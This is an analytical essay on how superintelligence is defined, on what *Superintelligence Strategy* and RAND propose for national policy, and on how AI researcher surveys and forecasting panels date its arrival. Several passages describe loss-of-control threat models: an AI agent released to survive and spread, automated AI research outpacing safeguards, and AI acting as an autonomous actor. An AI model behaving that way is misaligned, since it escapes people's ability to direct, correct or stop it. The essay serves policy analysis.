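# The expected arrival of superintelligence and what a national strategy for it must address

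## What superintelligence means and why a state would plan for it

Superintelligence is artificial intelligence (AI) that is vastly better than people at nearly all cognitive tasks. Nobody has built it yet. Many AI researchers now expect that somebody will, though their estimates of when differ by decades. The prospect matters to governments for security reasons, because a state that owned such a system might overpower its rivals or lose control of the system. It also matters for the economy, because machines that outdo people at mental work could replace a large share of paid labour.

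*Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) sets out the most complete plan for a state's response. Dan Hendrycks directs the Center for AI Safety, a non-profit research group; Eric Schmidt is a former chief executive of Google; and Alexandr Wang then ran Scale AI, a company that prepares training data for AI developers. How urgent their plan seems depends partly on how one defines superintelligence.

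### Good, Bostrom and Hendrycks

I. J. Good, a British mathematician who had worked on wartime codebreaking with Alan Turing, gave the first well-known definition of superintelligence in a 1965 article. He defined an "ultraintelligent machine" as one that can far surpass all the intellectual activities of any person, however clever. This is a very high standard, since the machine must far surpass even the cleverest person in every field. Good set it that high because designing machines is itself an intellectual activity, so a machine that met the standard could design better machines than any engineer. He expected an "intelligence explosion" to follow.

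The philosopher Nick Bostrom loosened the definition in his book *Superintelligence* (2014) to any intellect that greatly exceeds human cognitive performance in virtually all domains of interest. Under this definition, a superintelligence can be bad at a few things, and it can be an enhanced brain as well as a computer. Bostrom also described three forms. A speed superintelligence does what a human mind does, only much faster. At ten thousand times human speed, it would read a book in seconds and write a doctoral thesis in an afternoon. A collective superintelligence consists of many lesser minds, organised so well that together they far outperform any existing mind or institution. A quality superintelligence works at least as fast as a person and is vastly smarter, roughly as a person is smarter than a chimpanzee.

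The forms matter to a strategist because each requires different inputs. More chips let a developer run the same model faster or in more copies, but they do not by themselves make each copy smarter. A state can therefore learn something about the speed and number of a rival's AI systems by counting its chips, but much less about their quality.

Hendrycks and colleagues use the word only for AI, and their abstract contains the definition given at the start. Their executive summary has a weaker wording, in which "superintelligent" AI surpasses humans in nearly every domain, so a system one per cent better than people would qualify. Neither wording comes with a test. The abstract doesn't define "vastly", and neither wording specifies whether the comparison is with an average person or the best specialist alive. Two observers could therefore agree about everything a system does and still disagree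 about whether it is superintelligent. Researchers who track progress tend to measure something narrower, such as the time horizon, which is the length of task a model can complete at a stated success rate, usually 50%. Task length is measured by how long a skilled human would take.

### AGI and the other neighbouring terms

Many forecasts and policy papers concern something other than superintelligence, and an example helps distinguish the terms. Jim Mitre, who directs work on global and emerging risks at the US research organisation RAND, asked in testimony to a US Senate subcommittee what the government would do if a company announced a model equivalent to a million programmers, each as capable as the top 1% of human ones (Mitre, 2025, *Artificial General Intelligence's Five Hard National Security Problems*). Suppose, beyond his example, that the model also handles contracts, accounts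 and engineering drawings about as well as a competent professional, but has no robot body.

| Term | What would have to be true | Does the example system qualify? |
|---|---|---|
| Artificial general intelligence (AGI) | AI is about as capable as a skilled human across most cognitive work | Yes |
| High-level machine intelligence (HLMI) | Unaided machines do every task better and more cheaply than human workers | No: it cannot lay bricks, and at the law it only equals a person |
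| Full automation of labour | Machines could take over every occupation completely | No: nurses, cooks and builders keep their work |
| Transformative AI | AI brings about a change on the scale of the agricultural or industrial revolution | Perhaps: it depends on how widely people use it |
| Superintelligence (Hendrycks and colleagues) | AI is vastly better than humans at nearly all cognitive tasks | No: no copy far outdoes the best humans |
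| Collective superintelligence (Bostrom) | Many lesser minds together far outperform any existing mind or institution | Perhaps, if a million copies cooperate well |

High-level machine intelligence (HLMI) and full automation of labour are terms from surveys of AI researchers. Both describe what machines could do, whether or not anyone uses them. HLMI is defined by tasks and full automation by occupations, but the two conditions are nearly the same because occupations are made up of tasks. Both also cover physical work and require machines to be cheaper than human workers, while superintelligence requires neither. A machine that outthought every scientist but cost more to run than human workers would be superintelligent but would not qualify as HLMI. AI therefore need not reach these milestones in a fixed order.

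AGI is the most loosely defined of these terms. Mitre and Predd, in *On the Geopolitics of AGI*, use it to mean human-level or superhuman-level cognition across a wide variety of tasks, which makes superintelligence one kind of AGI. Other writers treat AGI as the stage before superintelligence.

### The US government's "Super Intelligence"

The vocabulary became even more confusing on 22 September 2026, when President Trump told the UN General Assembly that US documents would from then on replace "artificial" with "super". *Trump's 'Super Intelligence' Rebrand Creates A Bigger AI Problem* (Tech Times UK, 2026) pointed out the next day that "super intelligence" already described hypothetical machines that exceed human capabilities across broad tasks. *Does the Trump Administration’s Campaign to Rebrand AI as ‘Super Intelligence’ Matter?* (Hendrix, 2026) traces Trump's complaint about the word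 "artificial" to July 2025.

On 29 September Trump signed Executive Order 14434, "Inaugurating the Era of Super Intelligence". It requires executive agencies to write "Super Intelligence" and "SI" in place of "Artificial Intelligence" and "AI" in correspondence, websites, reports and other non-statutory documents. Hindustan Times' *Donald Trump issues order ‘inaugurating era of Super Intelligence’* reproduces the full text. Section 1 justifies the name by the powers of today's most advanced systems, but Section 3 applies it to everything that federal law already defines as artificial intelligence. That definition, as summarised in Mondaq's *Executive Order Rebrands AI As “Super Intelligence”*, covers any machine-based system that makes predictions, recommendations or decisions towards objectives that people have set, so it includes film recommenders.

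Arnold & Porter's *What's In A Name?* (2026) advises companies that the order changes no statute, places no duty on private parties and carries no penalty. Agencies have adopted the term anyway. IBTimes UK's *'The Path To Losing All 50 States'* reports that the Food and Drug Administration began using it in public communications on 16 November. Late that month, Trump announced that the Securities and Exchange Commission, which regulates listed companies, would soon make the term mandatory. A binding requirement would probably need formal rulemaking and could face a free-speech challenge, according to The Straits Times' *Trump says US regulator plans to mandate use of 'super intelligence' term* (2026).

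Using "superintelligence" in two senses has practical consequences. On 23 September Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar proposed a ban on superintelligence. Roll Call's *AI ‘superintelligence’ ban proposed by Casar, Sanders* (2026) describes the ban as aimed at one type of AI. Six days later the executive branch applied the term to every type. Under that usage, the proposal would also ban film recommenders. Official titles that include the term also don't show that a machine smarter than people is at issue. The White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a set of voluntary company commitments, and the "Super Intelligence Force" reported in Carter's *Trump announces 'Super Intelligence Force' led by DNI Jay Clayton* (2026) both follow the new usage.

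A second definition may come. The order gave Michael Kratsios, the president's science and technology assistant, 60 days, until 28 November 2026, to send Trump draft legislation defining "Super Intelligence" in a way that reflects the capabilities in section 1. By 4 December there was no public sign that he had done so, and the content of any draft is unknown. He may still have sent one, because the order does not say whether the proposal will become public, as Arnold & Porter note. Only Congress can change the statute. If a definition that fitted only the most advanced systems replaced the present one throughout federal law, much ordinary software would fall outside rules that now cover it.

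### Planning before the date is known

A government that waits for superintelligence to arrive before planning may not know when to start. Mitre and Predd call even the threshold for AGI "unknown, potentially unknowable". They expect increasingly advanced AI to transform economies and militaries whether companies cross that threshold today or tomorrow.

Long lead times are a second reason to plan. Chip factories, secure data centres and inspection agreements all take years to put in place. The case for starting a five-year measure now depends on the chance that superintelligence would arrive before a delayed start had finished, multiplied by the harm the measure would prevent. A 5% chance of a trillion-dollar loss would justify spending up to 50 billion dollars to remove it. But if the loss is human extinction, the same calculation will justify almost any measure, including steps that make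 war more likely. Planners therefore have to count any new dangers a measure creates against its benefits.

The expectation of superintelligence can also do damage by itself. A government that wrongly believes its rival is close to building it may sabotage a project that would never have worked. Hendrycks and colleagues recall that Bertrand Russell, ordinarily a pacifist, proposed preventive nuclear strikes on the Soviet Union, and that the United States seriously considered crippling China's nuclear programme in the early 1960s.

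A state can plan for superintelligence without being confident that it will arrive soon. The workshop report *AI National Security Scenarios* concludes that governments must prepare for a full range of developments, including AGI or superintelligence within five years. That range also includes slow progress, so a sensible plan starts with measures that would be worth having whether progress is fast or slow. Some of the dangers do not depend on superintelligence. For example, an AI system that is good at biology could help a terrorist make a pathogen even if it is bad at everything else.

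### The threats in *Superintelligence Strategy*

Hendrycks and colleagues name three threats: rival states, rogue actors (terrorist groups and small pariah states), and loss of control over AI.

Their account of rivalry begins with economics. Many capable AI agents can do the work of a skilled workforce, so a country can turn capital into labour. Its economic weight then depends on how good its AI is and how much compute it has (the processing capacity, mostly specialised chips in data centres, used to train and run AI). The military argument is that AI might help a state develop a weapon that overwhelms its opponents while leaving nuclear deterrence intact, such as a cyberweapon that suddenly destroys a country's infrastructure. Or AI might bring a strategic monopoly, in which one state's lead removes its rivals' ability to resist, including their nuclear deterrent. Sensors that reveal every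 submarine or a missile defence that stops any retaliation could contribute to that. Their account includes no probabilities for these possibilities, and some may prove physically hard to achieve, however clever the designer.

The main example of a rogue actor is Aum Shinrikyo, the Japanese cult that released sarin in the Tokyo subway in 1995, killing 13 people and injuring more than 5,000 despite its limited expertise. An AI system could supply the missing expertise. Hendrycks and colleagues point out that some systems without safeguards already outperform experts on many virology tests, though these tests measure knowledge, and growing a virus also takes equipment and practical skill. They also describe an attack on infrastructure in which a hacker switches digital thermostats on and off every few minutes until the power surges burn out transformers that can take years to replace.

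In both fields they think attackers have the advantage, because cures take longer to develop than outbreaks take to spread, and the operators of power and water systems often leave software unpatched for years. From this they derive a rule that states should let a technology spread if it favours defence and restrict it if it favours attack and could cause catastrophe. If it favours attack but the harm stays local, they consider the choice open to debate. The rule applies directly to open-weight models, because anyone can download their weights, the learned numbers that make up a trained model.

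Loss of control means that people can no longer direct, correct or stop an AI system. It could happen slowly, as companies and armies hand over decisions to AI because competitors that do so win, until switching the systems off would do too much harm. One person could also release a capable AI agent with instructions to survive and spread. Automated AI research, in which AI systems develop their successors with little or no human work, could also advance faster than its safeguards.

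Hendrycks and colleagues write that if a state ran such research at full speed, losing control would be "highly likely and the default", because present safeguards are only partly reliable and nobody can safely rehearse the later stages. Those are good reasons for worry, but they do not establish a probability. Their comparison with 1945 is more telling, because it shows how rivalry adds to the danger of losing control. Before the first atomic test, the physicist Arthur Compton set three in a million as the highest acceptable risk of igniting the atmosphere. They suggest that officials afraid of losing an AI race might tolerate a risk above 10%.

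### Its answers, and the strategies it rejects

Against these threats, Hendrycks and colleagues propose deterrence, nonproliferation and competitiveness. Under the form of deterrence they call Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), states would hold back from any bid for AI dominance because they expect rivals to sabotage it. Nonproliferation is aimed at terrorists. Governments would track advanced chips and protect model weights from theft, and AI companies would build systems that detect and refuse malicious requests. Competitiveness includes domestic chip factories in case of a crisis over Taiwan, AI in the armed forces, easier immigration for AI scientists, legal rules for AI agents and help for societies disrupted by automation.

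The paper's weakest answer is to the gradual loss of control. It says that competitive pressure to adopt AI drives people to depend on it, but the competitiveness it describes requires adopting more. It also calls for care in military use and legal limits on AI agents, which may help but do not remove the pressure.

Hendrycks and colleagues reject three other strategies. The hands-off strategy would impose no tests on developers and no export controls on chips, and it would encourage the open release of advanced weights. Its supporters argue that AI favours defence and that regulation would let China win. Hendrycks and colleagues reply that attackers have the advantage in biology and infrastructure. A moratorium would halt development immediately or once tests revealed dangerous capabilities. They object that militaries want those capabilities and that states cannot verify that others are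 keeping an agreement.

The monopoly strategy would concentrate development in one project. The U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, has suggested a Manhattan Project for this purpose. Satellites would easily spot the project's facility, and the argument goes that China would attack or otherwise obstruct it rather than accept permanent inferiority.

The case against the hands-off strategy depends on the claim that attackers have the advantage. Hendrycks and colleagues dismiss an international consortium modelled on CERN, the European physics laboratory, in a single sentence because policymakers have shown less interest in it, which is not an argument against the idea. Their objection that a moratorium would be hard to verify also applies to deterrence, because a state can deter only the projects it can see. They want more transparency into data centres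 to keep deterrence stable, and that transparency would also make a moratorium easier to check.

### RAND's five problems

Mitre's testimony drew on a paper that he had written with his RAND colleague Joel Predd earlier in 2025. Their five problems largely overlap with the three threats:

1. AGI might suddenly produce a "wonder weapon" that gives its first owner a decisive advantage. Hendrycks and colleagues call this a superweapon.
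2. AGI might shift the foundations of national power more gradually, through the economy, the armed forces or society. The counterpart is their argument about chips and labour.
3. AGI might enable people without expertise to build weapons of mass destruction, which is the terrorism threat.
4. AGI might act with enough autonomy to count as an actor in its own right, which falls under loss of control.
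5. The pursuit of AGI might cause instability, whether or not anyone achieves it.

RAND thus divides into three problems most of what *Superintelligence Strategy* treats as one, competition between states. The division is useful because the remedies differ. A slow shift in power calls for investment and wide adoption, a wonder weapon calls for good intelligence about rivals, and instability calls for reliable communication with them. According to NSI's summary of a talk by Mitre, *Artificial General Intelligence's Five Hard National Security Problems* (2025), he also stressed that progress on one problem can worsen another. Threats of sabotage, for example, may discourage a bid for a wonder weapon but also make a crisis more dangerous. *Superintelligence Strategy* mostly presents its three answers as reinforcing one another and gives too little attention to such conflicts.

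An official can use RAND's list to test a plan, but the list does not contain a strategy. Neither list has a separate entry for the danger that a government or company might use such a system against its own population. Hendrycks and colleagues warn that AI surveillance might enable an unshakable totalitarian regime, but they present this as something a state might do after winning the race, and they do not include the planning government itself among their three threats.

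## What AI researchers and forecasting panels expect

*Superintelligence Strategy* begins with the claim that superintelligence is "now anticipated by AI researchers". Pollsters have asked AI researchers about the future of their field since 2012, so there is evidence to check the claim against. But most of their questions are about machines that match or outdo people at work, and only a few are about what might come after.

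### Surveys of researchers from 2012 to 2024

The philosophers Nick Bostrom and Vincent Müller ran one of the first of these surveys in 2012 and 2013. They wrote to about 550 people in four groups: participants in a conference on the theory of AI, participants in conferences on AGI, members of the Greek AI association, and the 100 most cited authors in the field. About 170 (31%) replied. Bostrom and Müller defined high-level machine intelligence (HLMI) as machine intelligence that can carry out most human professions at least as well as a typical human. The median respondent gave a 50% chance of HLMI by some date between 2040 and 2050, a 90% chance by 2075, and a 75% chance that superintelligence would follow within 30 years of HLMI. About two fifths of the replies came from participants in the AGI conferences, who were unusually interested in such systems.

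AI Impacts, a research group in Berkeley, California, has since run the longest series of surveys, asking nearly identical questions in 2016, 2022, 2023 and December 2024. It invited researchers who had published at NeurIPS and ICML, two leading machine-learning conferences, to the first two rounds, and added four more venues in 2023. Its definition of HLMI is much stricter than Müller and Bostrom's because it requires machines to do every task better and more cheaply than people. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Stewart and colleagues, 2024) reported the 2023 round, which drew 2,778 replies.

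The results of the fourth round of the AI Impacts survey appeared in September 2026. According to a Hungarian news report, Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026), AI Impacts invited 19,874 researchers, received 2,052 replies and analysed 1,580 of them after removing replies from people it had invited by mistake.

| Survey | Replies | Response rate | Even chance of HLMI | Even chance of full automation of labour |
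|---|---|---|---|---|
| Müller and Bostrom, 2012–13 | about 170 | 31% | 2040–2050 | not asked |
| AI Impacts, 2016 | 352 | 21% | 2061 | late 2130s |
| AI Impacts, 2022 | 738 | 17% | 2060 | 2164 |
| AI Impacts, 2023 | 2,778 | 15% | 2047 | 2116 |
| AI Impacts, 2024 | 2,052 | 10% | 2042 | 2098 |

In late 2019, between the AI Impacts rounds, Zhang and colleagues ran a survey on when machines would be able to do "every or almost every task" humans can do (*Forecasting AI Progress*, 2022). They contacted some of the 2016 respondents again. The resulting forecast was a 50% chance by 2060, so opinion had hardly changed after three years of progress.

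The HLMI date then moved 13 years earlier in the fourteen months between the 2022 and 2023 surveys, a period that included the launches of ChatGPT and GPT-4, and another five years earlier by the end of 2024. Most researchers had evidently not foreseen what those systems would do, or they would have revised their forecasts less. Every revision has also been towards an earlier date, which is a bad sign for the forecasts' accuracy, because someone who can predict the direction of their next revision should make it now. Researchers gave the newest date, 2042, before they had seen any of the models of 2025 and 2026.

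### How the answers become a date

Grace and colleagues calculated the year 2047 from three pairs of numbers per respondent, each matching a probability with a number of years. They gave half of the respondents three probabilities (10%, 50% and 90%) and asked how many years it would take to reach each. They gave the other half three periods (10, 20 and 40 years for HLMI) and asked how likely machines were to reach the milestone within each.

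In 2023, survey respondents who were given fixed probabilities and asked for the matching number of years gave median answers of 5 years for a 10% chance of HLMI, 20 years for 50% and 50 years for 90%, according to *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?* (Adamczewski, 2024), a reanalysis published by AI Impacts. To estimate each respondent's probabilities for the years in between, Grace and colleagues fitted a curve to the three answers. They used the gamma distribution, a family of curves that start at zero and climb towards 100%, with two adjustable numbers, a shape and a scale. For a respondent who gave the three median answers, a shape of 1.5 and a scale of 17 years fit well, giving 10% at 5 years, 50% at 20 years and 88% at 50 years.

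A curve with two adjustable numbers cannot pass through every set of three points, and it fit some respondents' answers poorly. One respondent gave a 90% chance for a date 150 years away, but the fitted curve put it at 99.98%. Adamczewski found extremely poor fits for more than 15% of the answers he examined. But when he substituted curves that pass through all three points, the combined forecast barely changed.

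For every calendar year, Grace and colleagues read each respondent's probability off the curve and took the mean. The mean reaches 50% in 2047, but no individual respondent need have put the chance at 50% for that year. If one researcher gives HLMI a 95% chance by 2047 and another gives it 5%, the mean is 50%.

Using the mean also keeps the combined chance of full automation below 80% until 2843, because a minority of respondents think it close to impossible even then. Adamczewski prefers the median, which is unaffected by how extreme the outlying answers are, but he has very low confidence that it is an improvement. The median preserves less of the disagreement than the mean does, so it makes the combined forecast look more certain.

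### Two questions, 69 years apart

Since occupations are made up of tasks, full automation of labour should arrive no later than high-level machine intelligence (HLMI). Yet respondents in 2023 predicted HLMI in 2047 and full automation in 2116, 69 years later. Individual respondents may not have contradicted themselves, because AI Impacts assigned the questions at random and mostly different people answered each one, with 1,714 answering about tasks and 774 about occupations. But random groups of that size should hold similar opinions, so most of the gap must have come from the wording or setting of the questions.

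Grace and colleagues do not know which difference between the task and occupation questions led to the different answers. Only the task question told respondents to assume that science would continue without major disruption. Before the occupation question, respondents estimated when machines could replace truck drivers, surgeons, retail salespeople and AI researchers, then thought of a job likely to be among the last that machines could replace. Considering specific jobs may have reminded them of obstacles they did not think of when asked about "every task". Some may also have estimated when employers would adopt the machines, though the question asked only when machines could do the work.

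How much a planner should trust the later date depends on which explanation is right. It deserves more trust if the concrete examples made people think harder, and less if respondents confused feasibility with adoption. If respondents gave a later date because of physical work, it should also carry less weight in a forecast of superintelligence, which requires no such work.

Answers to the task question also depended on how it was framed. Respondents given fixed probabilities put an even chance of HLMI 17 years away, while those given fixed years put it 34 years away. Grace and colleagues average the two because they cannot tell which is more accurate. They also cite an experiment by Ezra Karger and colleagues in which college graduates' estimates of existential risk from AI differed by a factor of nearly a million depending on how the question was asked. AI researchers are more used to numbers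 than the average graduate, but they have no special training in forecasting.

Articles that cite the surveys rarely report both dates. Adamczewski looked at 20 that cited the 2023 results and found that six gave only the earlier date, one gave both and the rest gave neither. He recommends a single pooled estimate, in which the median respondent gives a 20% chance that machines could do all tasks or occupations by 2048, 50% by 2073 and 80% by 2103. The experts behind this estimate disagreed widely. For 2048, a quarter of them gave a chance below 1% and another quarter a chance above 60%.

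The surveys are better evidence of how researchers' expectations have changed than of when these machines will arrive. AI Impacts repeats its wording, so any effect the wording has on the answers is present in every round. The occupation date moved 48 years earlier between 2022 and 2023 and another 18 years earlier in 2024, and the task date also moved earlier. The survey added four venues in 2023, but this does not explain the shift, since respondents from the two original conferences held very similar opinions to the rest. It is therefore safe to say that researchers came to expect these machines sooner, though whether they expect them in the 2040s or the 2090s depends on how the question is asked.

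### From human-level machines to superintelligence

AI Impacts also asked small groups of respondents, about 300 for each question in 2023, what would happen after HLMI. One question was about a version of Good's intelligence explosion argument, in which technological progress could become more than ten times faster in less than five years once AI systems do nearly all research and development. In all three rounds from 2016 to 2023, the median respondent thought this argument was about as likely as not to be broadly correct. In 2022, 54% gave it a probability above 40%, up slightly from 51% in 2016, according to the *2022 Expert Survey on Progress in AI*.

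Respondents gave lower probabilities when the question named a short deadline. The median chance of explosive technological progress was 20% within two years of HLMI and 80% within 30 years. For AI vastly better than humans at all professions, which is close to superintelligence, the median was 10% within two years and 60% within 30. The typical researcher thus considers a sudden jump possible but unlikely, and expects superintelligence to follow HLMI over decades.

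ChatGPT and its successors led researchers to expect HLMI 14 years sooner, but hardly changed these answers about the speed of progress after it. One reason may be that the question concerns a world nobody has observed, so news about present systems gives respondents little reason to change their answers.

Cybernews, an online security publication, polled 103 AI researchers between 1 and 9 October 2026 and asked about superintelligence by name. It described superintelligence as a system that considerably exceeds the best human experts across a wide range of intellectual fields. Playtech's *Cercetătorii avertizează asupra celui mai mare risc al AI*, a Romanian report on the poll, states that 20.6% expected such a system in six to ten years, 12.7% thought it would take more than 25 years, and 5.9%, or six people, believed it already existed. On AGI, 22.3% said it already existed, 24.3% expected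 it within two years, 19.4% expected it in three to five years, and 3.9% thought it impossible.

Most of the same researchers doubt that present methods are enough. Alliancy's *L'IA menace-t-elle l'humanité ?*, a French account of the poll, reports that 69.6% think superintelligence needs a technical breakthrough and more than half think AGI does. A news site ran the poll online without random sampling, and even a random sample of 103 would have a margin of error of about ten percentage points. The specialists probably mean different things by "AGI", since a fifth think it has arrived and others think it is decades off.

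### Who answers the surveys

Five out of six people whom AI Impacts contacted in 2023 did not reply, and they may think differently from those who did. To limit this bias, the organisation wrote individually to every author it could find, described the topic only as the future of AI progress, and offered each respondent 50 dollars. About 95% of those who answered one question reached the end, so few people quit because of the questions. In AI Impacts' *FAQ* (2025), Katja Grace, who leads the surveys, compares the response rate with the 4% for another large survey of AI researchers, by O'Donovan and colleagues.

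Sandkühler, Stewart and colleagues report in *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, the peer-reviewed version of the 2023 study, that most groups responded at similar rates. Some of the remaining bias is measurable. Researchers who had studied as undergraduates in Asia were 84% as likely to reply as the average invitee, and they expected HLMI 11 years earlier than the others. If they had replied at the average rate, the survey would have given a somewhat earlier date.

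A bigger gap is the probable under-representation of staff from the leading AI companies in the 2024 round. AI Impacts suspects this because it finds respondents through publications, and these companies publish less and less at the venues it uses, as Portfolio notes. Their absence could matter a lot. For *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (2026), Field, Douglas and Krueger interviewed 25 leading researchers from companies and universities in August and September 2025, and found academics more sceptical of explosive growth than people at the frontier companies. Company staff see unreleased models, which is a good reason to listen to them. But their livelihoods also depend on the belief that the models will keep improving, and people who never believed this are less likely to have taken the job.

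Career choice may bias the whole field in the same way, because people who are optimistic about AI may be more likely to work on it. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026), a review of forecasting methods, warns that expert surveys may over-represent people who are optimistic about what AI can achieve. Getting more AI researchers to reply to a survey would not correct for this.

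Critics have suspected that people worried about AI are more likely to reply to these surveys. In 2023 the median respondent gave a 5% chance that AI would cause human extinction or a similarly permanent and severe loss of human power. Grace checked for this bias by looking at respondents who had thought little or not at all about the social effects of smarter-than-human machines, and their median was also 5%. In the 2024 round the overall median rose to 10%, and the mean was 18.3%. Researchers disagreed about how to respond, with 34% saying they would be most optimistic about the next five years if AI progressed faster and another 34% if it slowed down.

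Interviews are more vivid than surveys but more prone to selection bias. Palisade Research, a non-profit that warns about AI risks, filmed interviews with 22 current and former employees of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic. It had released 12 of the interviews by the time SMARTmania's *Šance na vyhynutí lidstva existuje, tvrdí bývalý výzkumník velkých AI laboratoří* described the series. Geoffrey Irving, who has worked at OpenAI and DeepMind, compared humanity's chance of extinction to a coin toss. Palisade found its subjects through its own contacts and acknowledges that they are not representative, so the interviews show that serious concern exists inside the companies but not how common it is.

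### Expert panels, superforecasters and Metaculus

The Forecasting Research Institute, a non-profit that studies how well people predict, runs the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP). The institute periodically asks the same experts new questions so that it can eventually score their accuracy. It also asks superforecasters, people who have done exceptionally well in earlier forecasting tournaments.

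*Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) covers a survey from April and May. Its definition of AGI requires the AI to outperform a professional at the 90th percentile in every mainly non-physical occupation, so falling short in just one would delay the date. The median expert gave an 80% chance that most panellists would agree before 2100 that AGI exists. Assuming this happens, the median year was 2050 for experts and 2047 for superforecasters.

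The assumption is easy to lose when someone quotes the dates. If the chance of AGI before 2100 is 80%, and half of that falls before 2050, the chance of AGI by 2050 is about 40%. The year in which it reaches 50% must come later. (Medians from a panel do not multiply exactly, so this is an approximation.)

LEAP's questions about what the panel will conclude can also mislead. *Introducing LEAP*, the announcement of the panel's first results, originally gave the chance of a "rapid" AI scenario by 2030 as 23%. But LEAP had asked its experts what share of the panel would choose that scenario as the best description of the world in 2030. An expert who is certain that progress will be moderate could still answer 23% if he expects that share of his colleagues to choose the rapid scenario. The institute corrected the wording after readers objected.

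*Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* reports that the panel's median expert expects AI to be comparable to a "technology of the century" by 2040. According to Portfolio, the panel expected more progress than the general public in 71% of forecasts, but much less than the heads of the leading AI companies did.

Forecasters on Metaculus, a website where anyone can enter forecasts, give earlier dates. On 26 July 2026, the median forecasts on its AGI questions were August 2028 for "weakly general AI", from about 1,800 forecasters, and October 2032 for the "first general AI system", from about 1,900. Both questions require a system to pass a set of tests. For the "first general AI system", these include holding a long conversation in which judges fail to tell it from a person and assembling a model car from instructions.

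The 2032 and 2050 dates are forecasts of different events. A system could pass Metaculus's tests and still be worse than good lawyers, engineers and analysts at their jobs. The forecasters also differ. People who choose to answer AI questions on Metaculus probably follow the field closely and may be more impressed by it than a panel of recruited experts. Neither question is about superintelligence, and a system that met either definition might still fall well short of it.

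### Forecasts that have come due

Forecasts for 2047 can't be checked yet, but some shorter-term ones can. In a 2022 Forecasting Research Institute tournament, the median superforecaster gave a 2.3% chance that an AI system would win a gold medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad, the leading contest for school students, by the end of 2025, and the AI experts gave 8.6%. Systems from OpenAI and Google DeepMind reached gold-medal scores in July 2025. One surprise proves little, since events with a 2.3% chance sometimes happen. But in 2026 the institute concluded from recent benchmark results that its median expert was still substantially underestimating progress.

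The AI Impacts respondents have probably erred in the same direction. In 2023 they gave an even chance that AI would be able to research and write a high-quality machine-learning paper by 2042. *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (2026) describes an automated pipeline that has already produced ideas, run the experiments and written a paper that passed peer review at a workshop of a leading conference. Workshops have lower standards than the main conference, so this does not meet the survey's description, but it does make 2042 look late. The 2026 paper also notes that GPT-6 still fails some research debugging tasks that experienced people can complete in hours or days.

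In 1965 the economist and AI pioneer Herbert Simon predicted that within twenty years machines would be able to do any work a man can do. Forecasts of AI's effects on whole occupations have often been premature, as his was, while recent forecasts about tests have been too cautious. These errors are compatible because a test has clear questions and a known way of marking them, which developers can aim at, whereas much of an occupation has never been written down. Forecasters who underestimated progress on olympiad problems should expect more from AI than they did, but they cannot assume that their forecasts of high-level machine intelligence or superintelligence are off by as much.

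In a 2023 survey by Grace and colleagues, respondents gave a 10% chance that high-level machine intelligence (HLMI) would arrive by 2027. If 2027 passes without it, that will not discredit their forecast, because they gave that outcome a 90% chance.

### What well-known researchers say, and what they have at stake

Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, who shared the 2018 Turing Award for their work on neural networks, both estimated in 2023 that AI would probably surpass people in 5 to 20 years, though Hinton said he had little confidence in the figure. He had just left Google, in part to speak more freely. Bengio is a university professor who has since founded LawZero, a non-profit that tries to build safer AI. Neither gains much commercially from raising alarm, although LawZero depends on donors who take the danger seriously. One reason for caution about Hinton's dates is that he said in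 2016 that hospitals should stop training radiologists because AI would outperform them within five years, and hospitals still employ radiologists.

The earliest dates come from people who run AI companies. Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, wrote in 2024 that "powerful AI", which he described as smarter than a Nobel Prize winner across most relevant fields, could come as early as 2026, though it might take much longer. In May 2026, his co-founder Jack Clark put the chance of AI systems building their own successors without human involvement at about 30% by 2027 and roughly 60% by the end of 2028, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic co-founder maps out how recursive AI improvement could outpace the humans...* (2026). Clark's forecast is about automated AI research, which might lead to superintelligence but is not the same thing.

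Both men own large stakes in a company whose value depends on investors believing that its models will soon be able to do much more. They also know better than most people what those models can do now. But Amodei has also called for slower development, which could cost Anthropic money. Some of their peers openly acknowledge the conflict of interest. SMARTmania reports that when Palisade's interviewers asked Mary Phuong of Google DeepMind about marketing, she encouraged viewers to be suspicious of her because a lab pays her.

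Sceptics have interests too. Yann LeCun, who shared the Turing Award with Hinton and Bengio, calls large language models "not a viable path" to human-level intelligence in Alliancy's *For Yann Le Cun, LLMs will not lead to human intelligence* (2026). He left Meta to start a company that builds a rival kind of AI, which learns how the physical world behaves, so his business would benefit if language models failed. Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and author who has built a large readership by criticising the industry, disputed in September 2026 that OpenAI's newest model was AGI. In his best-known essay, published in March 2022, eight months before ChatGPT's release, he wrote that deep learning was "hitting a wall". Andrej Karpathy, a founding member of OpenAI who was then running an education start-up, told the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel in 2025 that AGI was about a decade away.

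Among these sceptics, LeCun and Marcus think machines can reach human level, but by a different route. Karpathy's estimate of a decade is earlier than the date given a 50% chance in every survey of researchers since 2012. Much of the sceptics' disagreement with Amodei and Clark is about whether present methods are enough and whether it will take two years or ten. A government that delayed all preparation because these researchers are sceptical would be misreading most of them.

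### Expecting superintelligence and expecting it soon

"Anticipated by AI researchers" is a fair summary if it means that most of them take seriously the possibility that superintelligence will come within the lifetime of people now alive. Respondents to the 2023 survey gave HLMI a 50% chance by 2047, and their median estimate was a 60% chance that AI vastly better than people at all professions would follow within 30 years. Multiplying the two gives about a 30% chance of such AI by 2077. The answers imply a higher figure, because HLMI might come after 2047 and superintelligence might follow quickly enough to still arrive by 2077. The figure is higher again under Hendrycks and colleagues' definition of superintelligence, which leaves out physical work.

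The phrase "expected arrival" is misleading if readers take it to mean soon. Multiplying a 10% chance of high-level machine intelligence (HLMI) by 2027 by a 10% chance of superintelligence within two years after that gives a 1% chance of superintelligence by 2029. That is probably too low, because people who expect HLMI early may well also expect rapid progress afterwards. Even if the figure were several times higher, arrival this decade would still be a minority view among the people AI Impacts surveyed. Open letters with many signatures do not change this, because they show how many people share a concern but not how many were asked.

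For planning, the chance of an early arrival matters more than the date by which arrival is as likely as not, and researchers disagree most about that chance. Adamczewski gives the raw answers of the 2023 respondents who were asked for the chance of HLMI within ten years. The median was 10% and the mean 18.3%. About one in seven put the chance at 50% or more, and at least as many put it at zero.

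## What measured progress implies about timing

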